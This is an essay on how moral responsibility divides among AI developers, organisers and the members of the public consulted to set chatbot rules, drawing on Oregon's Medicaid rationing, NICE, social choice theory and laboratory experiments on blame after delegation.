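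Suppose that on a scale from 0 for death to 100 for full recovery, respondents rate living but needing a wheelchair at 60. If two patients will die without treatment, saving the one who would recover completely counts for 100, while saving the one who would need a wheelchair counts for only 60, although both would keep their lives and might value them equally.

The commission dropped an early draft that relied heavily on cost because it ranked some trivial treatments above life-saving ones. It then grouped the treatments into 17 categories, ranked them within each category by estimated benefit, and moved some by hand. Its 1991 list had 709 entries, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587.

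Oregon needed federal permission to go ahead, and in August 1992 the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. He wrote to Oregon's governor that there was considerable evidence that the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than anyone else's, a premise contrary to the Americans with Disabilities Act. His department objected in particular to the telephone survey, because it thought the ratings reflected stereotypes about disability. Many disabled people rate their own lives more highly than others expect.

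The plan's supporters replied that the list ranked treatments, not people, and would give insurance to many who had none, including disabled people. They had a point, and the refusal delayed that insurance. But the commission removed the survey ratings from its method and ranked the treatments again, and the federal government approved a revised plan in March 1993.

The respondents had done little wrong. They had answered a reasonable question about how bad it would be to need a wheelchair, and nobody had asked them whether disabled people should rank lower for treatment. The commission produced that ranking by putting their answers into its formula, so Sullivan sent his objections to the state, which had to correct the list.

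### NICE and the rule of rescue

Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. Its Citizens Council, a mini-public of 30 people, discussed the moral questions behind that advice. In 2006 the council considered the "rule of rescue", the ethicist Albert Jonsen's name for the urge to save an identifiable person from imminent death whatever it costs. A majority thought NICE should allow for the rule in exceptional cases.

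NICE decided not to adopt it. The 2008 edition of *Social Value Judgements*, NICE's guide to the principles its advisers should follow, explained that money spent on a rescue may leave other people without the care they need. NICE said it had to consider present and future patients who are anonymous and may have nobody to argue for them. Suppose a drug costs £100,000 for each extra year of good health, while the health service can usually buy such a year for £20,000. For each year the drug gives the person in danger, other patients then lose five.

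NICE may have been too strict. In 2009, after a government-commissioned review of access to expensive drugs, it began to give extra weight to treatments that extend the lives of people who are expected to die soon, which moved it some way towards what the council had wanted. Whichever policy was better, NICE treated the council's view as an argument it had to answer. Its refusal showed that it was free to say no, so if it had adopted the rule, it could not have blamed the council for the resulting deaths. OpenAI showed the same freedom when it turned down tailored political messages.

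### People who never agreed

The developer in the landlord case can't defend its rule by saying that people consented to it, because consent only lets someone waive her own rights. You can't lend a friend your neighbour's bicycle, even if everyone else in the street thinks you should. The participants could agree to let landlords use their own medical histories, but they couldn't agree on behalf of the woman with cancer, who had never heard of the exercise.

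Even a participant's vote is weak evidence that she has consented to anything for herself. She can rank one answer as the best of four without agreeing to bear its consequences, and she may not know what they are. If she voted against a rule that was adopted, she hasn't consented to it.

Users are in a slightly different position, because they choose to use the product. Someone who turns on a setting for harsh criticism, knowing what it does, can't complain much when the chatbot is harsh. But she consents by turning on the setting herself, and people who answered a survey a year earlier can't consent for her. Accepting long terms of service without reading them is a much poorer form of consent.

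Third parties have not even chosen the product. The applicant didn't use the landlord's chatbot, and the pensioners who received the frightening letters didn't use the consultant's. The German commission had people like them in mind when it wrote that those involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. A pedestrian didn't put the car on the road, so she shouldn't have to die to protect its passengers.

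There is a good argument that some rules can bind people who took no part. The commission suggests that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. Nobody would know beforehand who the victims would be, so the rule would have been in everyone's interest, including the victims'. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but was a good bet for them too. (The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and could not agree on cases in which all the people concerned are already in danger.)

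The argument depends on everyone benefiting. Suppose a town has 100,000 young people and 100,000 old people, and cars kill ten from each group every year. A rule that reduces this to seven from each group improves everyone's chances. A rule that reduces deaths among the young to two but increases deaths among the old to twelve saves the same number of lives, but old people have no self-interested reason to accept it. Similarly, if a chatbot urges anyone who describes a heart attack to call an ambulance, people who had no say in the rule have little to complain about. But a chatbot that helps landlords reject sick people benefits the landlords and harms people who were already unlucky.

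Majority support doesn't change this, because a right protects a person against what other people want. If 95% of a village voted to open one man's post, it would still be wrong for them to read it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps because they defeat the ordinary argument that a policy would please more people than it would upset. Rights are not absolute. Firefighters may break down the door of a burning house without the owner's permission, but the fire justifies this, and would do so even if the neighbours had voted against it.

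Majorities routinely impose costs on minorities by raising taxes, lowering speed limits or building airports near people's homes, and not every such cost violates a right. Democracies also usually let those who bear the costs vote, appeal to a court and campaign to reverse the decision. A decision made this way can be legitimate and still be wrong, and a survey's results are not a decision of this kind.

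### When public opinion can lessen blame

Developers may still have reason to consider public opinion, and it may sometimes help to excuse them. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) use public preferences about self-driving cars as a case study in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They treat data on public attitudes as an input to deliberation, which tests those attitudes against ethical principles. They argue that such data should matter more where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus. In a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews, Paulo and Kirchmair also argue that public opinion matters in regulating what self-driving cars do in moral dilemmas.

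A developer often has to choose without knowing the right answer. If informed and decent people weigh two values differently, the developer cannot look up the correct weighting, and its staff may have unusual tastes. Relying on good evidence of what many people value is then more reasonable than relying on the staff's hunch. If the choice later proves to be a mistake, the developer can say that it tried to find out what people valued.

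The German commission would allow a car manufacturer a similar excuse. It says that when an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that people could reasonably expect to reduce the risk. Consulting the public can be part of what we reasonably expect of a developer that makes a contested value choice. It can't be all of it, because an airbag maker that had only asked drivers how they wanted their airbags to inflate would have no excuse.

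The excuse should therefore apply only if reasonable people disagree about the question even when they know the facts, and none of the options violates anyone's rights. The developer must also have asked the people affected, told them what it knew, and let their answers influence its decision. Because the excuse is that it was reasonable to think the choice was right, it no longer applies once the developer has good reason to think otherwise.

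When someone shows a chatbot her first novel, it can be frank about the novel's faults or emphasize its strengths. Honesty and kindness are both valuable, and nobody has a right to a flattering review or a severe one. Suppose a developer shows 2,000 people, including many who write for pleasure, examples of both kinds of answer and research on how criticism affects beginners, then asks which they prefer. Most prefer frankness. The developer makes that the default, lets users switch to something gentler, and monitors the results.

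A year later, the developer finds that the frank answers have led many beginners to give up writing, which neither its staff nor the participants had expected. The default was a mistake, and the developer owes its users an explanation and a better default. But it is less to blame than a rival that chose the same default because its chief executive prefers bluntness. The participants are hardly to blame, since they gave honest answers to a hard question. If the developer keeps the default for another year because frank answers are cheaper to produce, the survey no longer excuses it.

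The landlord's chatbot doesn't meet these conditions, and a better survey wouldn't change that. The woman with cancer has a claim not to lose a home because of a guess about her illness, and the developer could have recognized this without a survey. If the developer asked a million randomly chosen people instead of a thousand, included tenants and people with cancer, and gave everyone a week to deliberate, it would only learn more accurately that most people wanted landlords to be able to turn away sick people.

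## How responsibility divides among many participants

Suppose a thousand people vote on a rule, a clear majority supports it, and the rule turns out to be harmful. Each supporter can truthfully say that the rule would have passed without her vote, and the developer can say that it only did what the vote required. If these are all good excuses, nobody is responsible for the rule. Asking the public would then remove the developer's responsibility without shifting it to anyone else.

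### Missing control and many hands

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody using a candle expects that. Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this division. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents may have had no reason to expect it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do.

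Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without a proper warning. This exception covers a lot of what chatbots do. A developer can predict that some customers will ask for frightening letters and that the model will sometimes write them, even though it can't predict the exact letter the model will write to a pensioner.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Suppose one official shortens a benefit form, another brings forward the deadline, and a third cuts training for the clerks who answer questions about the form. As a result, thousands of families lose their benefits. Each official controlled their own decision but made only a small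 change.

Matthias's responsibility gap comes from a lack of control over the system, while Thompson's problem of many hands comes from many people contributing to one outcome. Asking a thousand members of the public to help choose a model's rules adds to Thompson's problem because it adds a thousand contributors. It doesn't widen Matthias's gap, since rules from the public don't in themselves make a model harder to predict than rules from ten employees.

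Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. She gave four reasons: many people contribute to a program, developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies own software without being liable for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) applies her worry to AI agents and warns that responsibility for what they do may become too diffuse to have any effect.

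### When votes add up to something nobody wants

With many participants, the result may also be one that few of them support, or none. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to go five days without food. Three participants agree that the chatbot should answer if, and only if, it ought to respect an adult's choice in such matters and the information is harmless. They vote as follows:

| | Respect an adult's choice | The information is harmless | Answer the request |
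|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Maria | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each participant is consistent, but the majority isn't. It accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that, as all three agree, follows from them.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed that it can affect any group that votes on connected questions, and called it the discursive dilemma. The chatbot refuses if the organisers count the votes on the conclusion, but it answers if they count the votes on the premises and draw the conclusion themselves, even though only Asha wanted it to answer.

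Adding a third premise can produce a result that none of the participants wants. Suppose they also vote on whether the user is probably an adult, and they agree that the chatbot should answer only if all three premises are true. Asha now doubts that the user is an adult, Tom still thinks the information is dangerous, and Maria still wouldn't defer to an adult's choice. Each premise wins by two votes to one, so a chatbot that follows the majority on each premise will answer, even though all three participants think it should refuse.

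Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that, on connected questions like these, no rule can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all participants alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce complete and consistent collective judgments. Organisers must give up one of these conditions, and their choice can determine the result.

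Ratings have this problem too. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers, and its total output, which is the product of the other two. Each expert multiplies correctly. Their median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to 2,756 billion euros, but their median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. Something similar may have happened when OpenAI's participants, on average, wanted the same answer to be neutral in tone and to condemn discrimination.

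### Voting on a constitution one principle at a time

People who write an AI constitution together usually vote on each principle separately, as Americans did in Anthropic's 2023 experiment. In effect, they vote on premises but not on the conclusions the model later draws from them, such as what a chatbot should tell someone who wants to fast.

A high threshold helps less than one might expect. Suppose a constitution has k principles. To guarantee that at least one participant accepts all of them, each principle must win more than this share of the votes:

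(k − 1) / k

If fewer than one participant in k rejects each of the k principles, there are fewer rejections in total than participants, so at least one person has rejected nothing. With two principles, majority support for each is enough to guarantee such a person, which is why there had to be someone like Asha in the first example. With three principles, the guarantee requires more than two-thirds support for each. With 75, the number in the public constitution from Anthropic's experiment, it requires more than 98.7%.

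In practice, people's opinions overlap much more than in this worst case. Someone can also accept a constitution despite disliking a few of its principles, as members of a political party do with its manifesto. But support for each principle does not show that anyone supports what the chatbot does when it applies them all.

Anthropic's experiment also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares this method with simpler ones, such as choosing the option that a majority of the principles favor in each case. Where the methods disagree, the written constitution has left the decision open, and whoever chooses the method helps make it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises the related questions of whose principles a constitution contains, which conflicts it covers, and how it breaks ties.

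*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes reducing this problem by showing participants sample cases as well as principles. People who had chosen different principles would judge the same case, and the organisers would look for outcomes that many of them supported for different reasons. In the three-premise example, this would show that everyone wanted the chatbot to refuse.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes another remedy, which is to consider only consistent sets of judgments and choose the one closest to what people reported. In the three-premise example, accepting all the premises and answering contradicts six of the participants' twelve votes. Each participant's own set contradicts only four, and all three sets lead to refusing. In the original example, however, Asha's, Tom's and Maria's sets tie, each contradicting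 four of the nine votes. Asha's set leads to answering, while the other two lead to refusing. Someone has to break the tie without instructions from the participants on how to do so.

An organiser who knows about these problems and still asks only about principles has decided to risk a result that the participants would reject. If the chatbot then gives harmful advice about fasting, she can't blame the participants for advice that most or all of them opposed.

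### Whether the participants are responsible as a group

If no single participant is responsible, perhaps the participants are responsible together. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some groups can bear responsibility beyond that of their members. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, but no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List thinks that a company like this can itself be responsible, so it can bear blame beyond what its employees bear individually.

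To be morally responsible as a group, a group must meet three conditions. It must be an agent that can make moral judgments and act on them, it must have access to the relevant information, and it must control its choices. Companies, courts and states can meet all three. The pedestrians in a stampede can't, because they are just people who happen to be in the same place.

Survey participants are more like the pedestrians, since they answer separately, never meet, and have no way to act together or reconsider their answers as a group. A citizens' assembly comes closer to being a group agent, and might count as one while it sits, because its members hear evidence, argue and adopt a common position. The developer meets the conditions for group agency much better than either, because it has staff who study the harms its models may do, and it can change or withdraw a model. If group responsibility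 fills a gap here, the responsible group is therefore far more likely to be the company than the public.

Blaming only the company would be too easy on the people who run it. Thompson (2017) objects in *Designing Responsibility* that holding only an organisation responsible means treating all its members as equally guilty or excusing them all. List also thinks people can be individually responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, authorising them, or designing how it makes them. At a developer, these people might be the engineer who trains the model, the executive who approves the rule, and the researcher who decides how to count the votes.

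In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees ask which individuals are responsible for an outcome, leaving group agents aside. On their account, a person is responsible if she can act autonomously, contributed to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. If nobody meets these conditions, there is a "responsibility void". If different people are responsible for different features of the outcome, responsibility is "fragmented".

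The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks there is a responsibility void when everyone votes against the conclusion but the group adopts it because of their votes on the premises. Braham and van Hees disagree, because each member could have made the unwanted result less likely by voting against premises she believed. Their reply is fair for a hiring committee whose members know how the chair will combine their votes, but it is less convincing for Tom, who may not know which other principles are up for a vote or what the chatbot will do with them. The organisers also asked him for his honest opinion, so he could hardly be at fault for giving it.

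Some procedures can produce a responsibility void even when people may vote tactically. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports that Duijf and Van De Putte have worked out exactly when this can happen. Their results rule out a void if accepting a given premise always pushes the decision in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. A language model that weighs principles in context may not meet that condition. "Be frank" might make it more willing to discuss fasting when it also has the principle "trust the user", but less willing when it has "warn people about dangers". A participant who wants to stop the model from discussing fasting then can't tell whether to vote for or against "be frank".

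There may therefore be a void among the participants, but someone else may still be responsible. Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, meaning someone who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do. A developer that can overrule its participants is a dictator in this sense, at least over the wording of the rule. Bachmann and colleagues similarly exclude the developer from the "stakeholders" in their model of collective control because the developer ultimately decides what the system will be like.

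As long as the developer can overrule everyone, it is clearly responsible for the rule. The theorem becomes more relevant when the developer binds itself to a public decision. Responsibility is then more likely to fragment, with the members of an assembly responsible for allowing tailored messages and the developer responsible for releasing a model that can't tell persuasion from fraud.

### The influence of one vote

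Suppose a developer promises to follow a simple majority of 1,001 participants on whether to allow tailored political messages. One participant's vote decides the matter only if the other 1,000 split evenly. If each of them votes yes with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of this is:

P = C(1000, 500) × p^500 × (1 − p)^500

Here C(1000, 500) is the number of ways to choose 500 people out of 1,000. If p is 0.5, the chance is about 2.5%, or one in 40. It falls to about 0.017%, or one in 6,000, if p is 0.55, and to about one in 30 billion if p is 0.6. Someone who has no idea how the others lean, and so considers every value of p equally likely, should put her chance at one in 1,001.

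A small chance of deciding something important can still matter. If allowing the messages would lead to 50,000 frightening letters, a one-in-6,000 chance of deciding the outcome amounts, on average, to causing about eight of them, which is a good reason to read the question carefully. But this calculation assumes a binding vote, and OpenAI's survey was only advisory.

Responsibility also shouldn't be limited to decisive voters. If a harmful rule passes by 501 votes to 500, each supporter could have stopped it by voting the other way, so by that standard all 501 are responsible. If the same rule passes by 600 to 401, no single supporter could have stopped it, so nobody is responsible even though more people voted for it.

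List suggests a better test, which Braham and van Hees also use. Someone contributes to an outcome if her act belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce it, but wouldn't have been enough without her act. When 600 people vote yes and 401 vote no, any 501 of the yes votes are enough to win, and every vote in such a group is necessary to it. Each supporter belongs to at least one such group, so all 600 contributed to the outcome and the 401 opponents didn't.

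Thompson rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" for a similar reason. If it excused one person, it would excuse everyone who could have taken her place, and nobody would be responsible.

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. Kutz argues that each was still accountable for the destruction because he intentionally took part in what they did together, whether or not his own contribution changed the outcome.

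Kutz's argument shows that a participant can't excuse herself just by saying that her one answer made little difference, but she still isn't much like the airmen, who knew they were bombing a city. Most people who answer a survey think they are helping a company find out what the public wants, and they have no common plan to deceive pensioners. Kutz's principle better fits a participant who votes yes because she wants her party to frighten old people.

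The test of contribution also gives different results for binding and advisory exercises. If the developer has promised to follow the majority, the votes help to produce the rule. In an advisory exercise, the votes aren't necessary if the developer would have adopted the same rule anyway. This may have been the case for the participants who wanted OpenAI's models to write erotica.

### What participants owe

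Citizens are a useful comparison because they too have little influence over what others do in their name. The political theorist Eric Beerbohm argues in *In Our Name* (2012) that citizens of a democracy can be complicit in its injustices because they help to shape and support what it does. He concludes that they have duties in forming political opinions as well as in voting. Avia Pasternak, in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), is more concerned with who should pay when a state has done wrong. She argues that citizens who willingly help maintain their state can owe a share of the cost of putting things right, even if they aren't to blame for the policy.

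The two accounts can reach different conclusions about the same citizen. Suppose a democracy fights an unjust war, and a woman who has always opposed it pays her taxes and values her citizenship. Beerbohm asks whether she did enough to avoid being complicit. On Pasternak's account, she may owe her share of the compensation even if she did everything she could.

Neither account makes survey participants responsible for much. A citizen belongs to her state for years and can protest, join a party and vote again, whereas a participant may spend an hour on a survey and can't attend a board meeting or vote out the chief executive. The participant also has no part in maintaining the company and doesn't share its profits, so it would be strange to hold her liable for part of the harm it causes. A developer's directors, staff and shareholders are the people most like its citizens.

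Survey companies usually pay participants a small fee, which gives the participants some obligation to do the job properly. But the fee covers their time and honest answers, not responsibility for the AI product. An engineer who certifies a bridge charges much more, partly because she may be held responsible if it collapses.

Participants are also usually anonymous, for much the same reasons as voters. Someone who had to defend her views on sex or abortion to strangers might not give them honestly. But anonymity also prevents the pensioners from asking a participant why she supported tailored messages. An organiser can partly make up for this by collecting written reasons, as OpenAI did, but it then has to explain what it did with them.

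Participants' lack of knowledge is a more serious limit on their responsibility. A person who reads a two-paragraph description of political targeting can't be expected to predict a fraud that the developer's own experts missed. She is still responsible for reading the description, answering honestly, skipping any question she doesn't understand, and not supporting something she can see is cruel. If she clicks at random to collect the fee, she wrongs the organisers and, in a small way, the people the rule will affect.

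A survey respondent's duties mostly end with the survey, since she cannot monitor the model. If she learns from the news that the company misreported the survey, it would be good of her to speak up, but she may remember only that she once answered some questions about chatbots.

### Whether anyone is missing

The claim that there is a responsibility gap is most plausible if we look only at the participants and leave out whoever chose the question, the information and the voting rule. Most participants had a tiny influence and limited knowledge, so their blame may add up to very little even when the harm is great. In Anthropic's experiment, we can name the people who made those choices, because Huang and colleagues published a list of who did what. If the chatbot tells people how to fast because the organisers counted only the votes on premises, these are the people to ask about it.

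Thompson argues that people who could see that a procedure was likely to cause harm, and had the power to change it, can be responsible for that harm even if many others contributed to it. He calls this "design responsibility". He admits that many people may have shaped the procedure over many years, so he proposes assigning named people to oversee it. If it fails again, it will then be clear who should have corrected it.

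Adding participants doesn't create a gap in responsibility. If a developer surveys a million people instead of a thousand, each person has much less influence, but the same researcher wrote the question and the same executive approved the release.

Philosophers disagree about how serious responsibility gaps are in general. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", such as Matthias, who think the gap can't be closed, with writers who offer ways of dealing with it. One of these writers, Daniel Tigard, emphasises the duty to correct what went wrong. He has also argued that learning machines create no responsibility gap, because our practices of holding people responsible are more varied and flexible than the pessimists assume. We can demand an explanation, insist on repairs, or change someone's duties even when we can't find a culprit.

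This sceptical view fits public input exercises well, because a developer can owe the pensioners an explanation and a correction even if nobody there deserves severe blame.

John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option involves a serious moral loss, and whoever decides may carry the burden for life. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients with equal claims to it. Danaher thinks it is sometimes better to let a machine choose, because this spares a doctor from condemning one of them. Developers face hard choices too, such as how frankly a chatbot should answer a dying person who asks whether more treatment is worthwhile. If a hundred people make such a choice together, none of them has to bear it alone.

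But Danaher's argument is about machines, and it applies only where there is no good option. Letting a consultant frighten pensioners isn't a tragic choice, because the developer could have refused to allow it. Even after a tragic choice, it may be a relief that nobody deserves blame, but somebody still has to check how the rule is working.

Sometimes nobody is to blame because nobody did anything wrong. List compares such cases to a stampede that starts by freak accident, when the pedestrians, the police and the town council have all behaved properly. He doubts that we should call this a responsibility gap, since no responsibility is missing. A public input exercise can end the same way if the developer asks a good question, the participants think hard about it, and the resulting rule does harm nobody could have foreseen. The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* was different, because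 the company could have run its ferries properly.

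## How people assign blame after delegation or a vote

Being responsible for a harm is different from being held responsible for it. In the 1950s, many psychiatrists blamed autism on cold mothers, but the mothers hadn't caused it. A developer may care more about what people believe than about whether it is actually responsible, because customers, journalists and legislators act on their beliefs. If people blame a company less after it has consulted the public, the company benefits from consulting them, even if it is exactly as responsible as before.

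Economists have measured something similar in the laboratory by letting people hand an unpopular decision to someone else.

### Passing on an unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four. One player, the "dictator", could divide 20 points equally or choose an unfair split that gave nine points each to himself and a second player and one point each to the two receivers. He could also leave the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split and could not refuse to decide. Each point was worth three Swiss francs, then about $2.40.

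The receivers had no say in the split, but one of them, picked at random, could give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. Every receiver said beforehand what she would do in each possible case. Bartling and Fischbacher treated the points she took as a measure of whom she held responsible.

The main version had 144 participants. Another 132 played a version in which the dictator could delegate only to a die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. On average, the receivers took these amounts:

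| What happened | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| He delegated, and the second player chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| He delegated, and the second player chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| He delegated to a die, which chose the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A dictator could therefore avoid more than two-thirds of the punishment by letting the other player make the unfair choice. In the version with a die, a dictator who chose the unfair split himself lost 4.64 points, and one who rolled the die lost about a third less.

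Many dictators took advantage of this. When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with 17% when receivers could not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When 96 other students played ten rounds, receivers did not learn to punish delegating dictators more, and the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

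The experiment models a binding decision better than a survey, because the dictator could not overrule the second player, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could overrule their participants. The second player also shared the profits, but someone who answers a survey gets the same small fee whatever the company does next. The pensioners who received the consultant's letters might find it harder to be angry with her than the receivers did with a player who had just gained nine points.

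### A measure of responsibility that fits the punishments

To explain whom the receivers punished, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that people hold a player responsible for an outcome to the extent that he made it more likely. Suppose an observer thinks that the unfair split has probability p₀ before anyone moves and probability p₁ once the dictator has delegated. If the second player then chooses the unfair split, the probability rises to 1, and the dictator's share of the total increase is:

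share = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

If delegating makes the unfair split less likely, the dictator's share is zero. In the main version, about 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split, and second players who decided chose it 40% of the time. The dictator's share is (0.40 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 2%, and the second player's is the other 98%.

This measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for the unkindness of a player's act and 21% for the inequality of the outcome.

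This measure would be a poor guide to who is really responsible, though, and Bartling and Fischbacher offer it only as a simple way to capture part of what people mean by responsibility. Suppose everyone is 90% sure that a ruthless developer will allow manipulative letters. It hands the decision to an assembly that has a 60% chance of allowing them, and the assembly does. The developer has no responsibility by this measure, because delegating made the letters less likely. A more scrupulous developer that people thought only 10% likely to allow the letters would have more than half the responsibility if it did exactly the same thing, so the measure would excuse a developer for having a bad reputation.

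### Agents and powerless intermediaries

People may also behave worse when someone else acts for them. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders.

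Something similar could happen in a public input exercise. A participant may support a risky rule because she assumes the company's experts will catch any problem, and the experts may approve it because the public asked for it. The rule could then be worse than either would have chosen alone. The experiments don't test this, but they give developers a reason to make sure somebody feels responsible for the final text.

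Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested what happens when the intermediary has no real choice, unlike the second player in the Zurich experiment. One player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell an intermediary the right to split it. An observer could then reduce the first player's earnings. Sixty-four people took part, and each played every role once.

When the first player kept the $10, observers took away $5.22 on average. When he sold the right to split the money for $10, they took $4.30. At that price the intermediary had nothing to share and no decision to make. The poorer player got nothing in either case, but selling reduced the first player's punishment by almost a fifth. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* describes another experiment in which people who delegated an unfair decision faced less punishment, even though their agent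 had no power to choose a fair outcome.

The effect varies between experiments. In one of Coffman's variants, the first player chose whether to allow a third party to take money, and using the third party made no clear difference to punishment. For a gain of $10, punishment averaged $4.08 when the first player did not allow taking and $3.67 when he did. In a later variant with 24 participants, the intermediary could take the money from the receiver and pass it on, and punishment for a gain of $10 fell from $7.67 to $6.38, though Coffman describes these data as fewer and noisier. Deceiving pensioners is more like taking something from them than refusing to share, so it is uncertain how much involving other people would reduce the blame on a developer that allowed it.

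Intermediaries can reduce credit as well as blame. In a separate study, Coffman found that people rewarded charitable giving less when the charity's role as an intermediary was more prominent. A developer that asks the public to choose a rule may likewise get less praise if the rule turns out well.

### What lower punishment shows

These experiments show that a self-interested developer could benefit from having someone else choose an unpopular rule, but not that this makes the developer less responsible.

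One reason for doubt is that the receivers in Zurich treated identical acts differently. A dictator who delegated lost 0.24 points when the second player turned out to be fair and 1.31 when the second player turned out to be unfair, although he had done the same thing with the same control and knowledge. This may not be a mistake. We also blame a drunk driver more if he hits a child than if he gets home safely, and philosophers disagree about whether we should.

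Coffman's result is harder to defend. The first player wanted the same money, got it, and left the poorer player with nothing, whether or not he went through a powerless intermediary. If $5.22 was the right punishment for keeping the $10, then $4.30 was too lenient for using the intermediary. Calling the act "selling" doesn't change who was responsible for the result, even if the word makes it seem more respectable than grabbing the money, a possibility Coffman considered.

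Punishment also measures more than blame. A receiver with one point may take points from a player with nine out of envy, or to make the result more equal. She could also take only seven points in total, so any point she took from the second player was one she could not take from the dictator. This limit mattered because 29 of 71 receivers took all seven points from a dictator who chose the unfair split himself. If these receivers thought that a delegating dictator and an unfair second player each deserved to lose seven points, they could not show it. The limit partly built in the assumption that responsibility is a fixed total, which is false of blame.

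Someone could object that being responsible just means being held responsible by other people. In *Descriptive AI Ethics*, Lima and Cha (2021) quote a version of this idea, that people's ordinary understanding of agency always shapes how they ascribe responsibility. They recommend that philosophers propose questions for researchers to ask the public, then use the answers to refine their arguments.

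Even if responsibility depends on our practices of blaming people, those practices include changing our minds. When people learned more about autism, they stopped blaming mothers for it and concluded that the mothers had never been responsible. People's judgments after they learn who controlled a decision are therefore better evidence of responsibility than their first reactions. A survey can record those first reactions, but someone still has to examine the reasons for them.

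### Groups that vote

Consulting the public involves many people in a developer's decision. In *Shared Responsibility in Collective Decisions* (2019), El Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig argue that people make decisions in groups partly to lighten the burden of responsibility. Deciding together can reduce regret, stress and the risk of punishment. This helps explain why a team that must write a rule on suicide or abortion might want the public's help even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

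Sharing a decision can also make people less careful about the harm it does. In the main experiment of *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), participants could earn money by agreeing to the killing of mice. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and eight mice died if at least one member agreed. Significantly more people agreed in the groups.

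Refusing in a group saves the mice only if the other seven members refuse too. If each of them agrees with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all seven refuse is:

P = (1 − q)⁷

If q is 0.2, a member's refusal has about a 21% chance of saving the mice. If q is 0.5, the chance is less than 1%, so she may conclude that she would be giving up the money for nothing. In an earlier version of the study, Falk and Szech report that participants' beliefs about whether their choice would be decisive were a main cause of the results, and that the effect grew when participants repeated the experiment.

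Public input exercises rarely have this structure. A single participant can't impose a rule on everyone else, and she earns nothing extra by supporting a harmful one. She may still take less care with a question if she thinks her answer won't matter. A vote by a developer's own committee to approve a rule is a closer comparison, because its members may gain from a popular product and each may expect the others to approve the rule anyway.

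It is less clear how those affected by a vote blame individual voters. Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2015), in *Pivotality and responsibility attribution in sequential voting*, had people vote one after another on how to divide money between themselves and recipients. The recipients could not vote, but they could punish individual voters. They punished the voter who cast the decisive vote significantly more than the others for an unpopular result. Some voters seemed to vote strategically so that a later voter would have to cast the decisive vote.

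Suppose three people vote in turn for an unfair split. The second vote secures the majority, so the second voter is decisive and the third is not. It seems unfair to punish the second voter more just because she voted second. List defends an account of contribution on which all three contributed.

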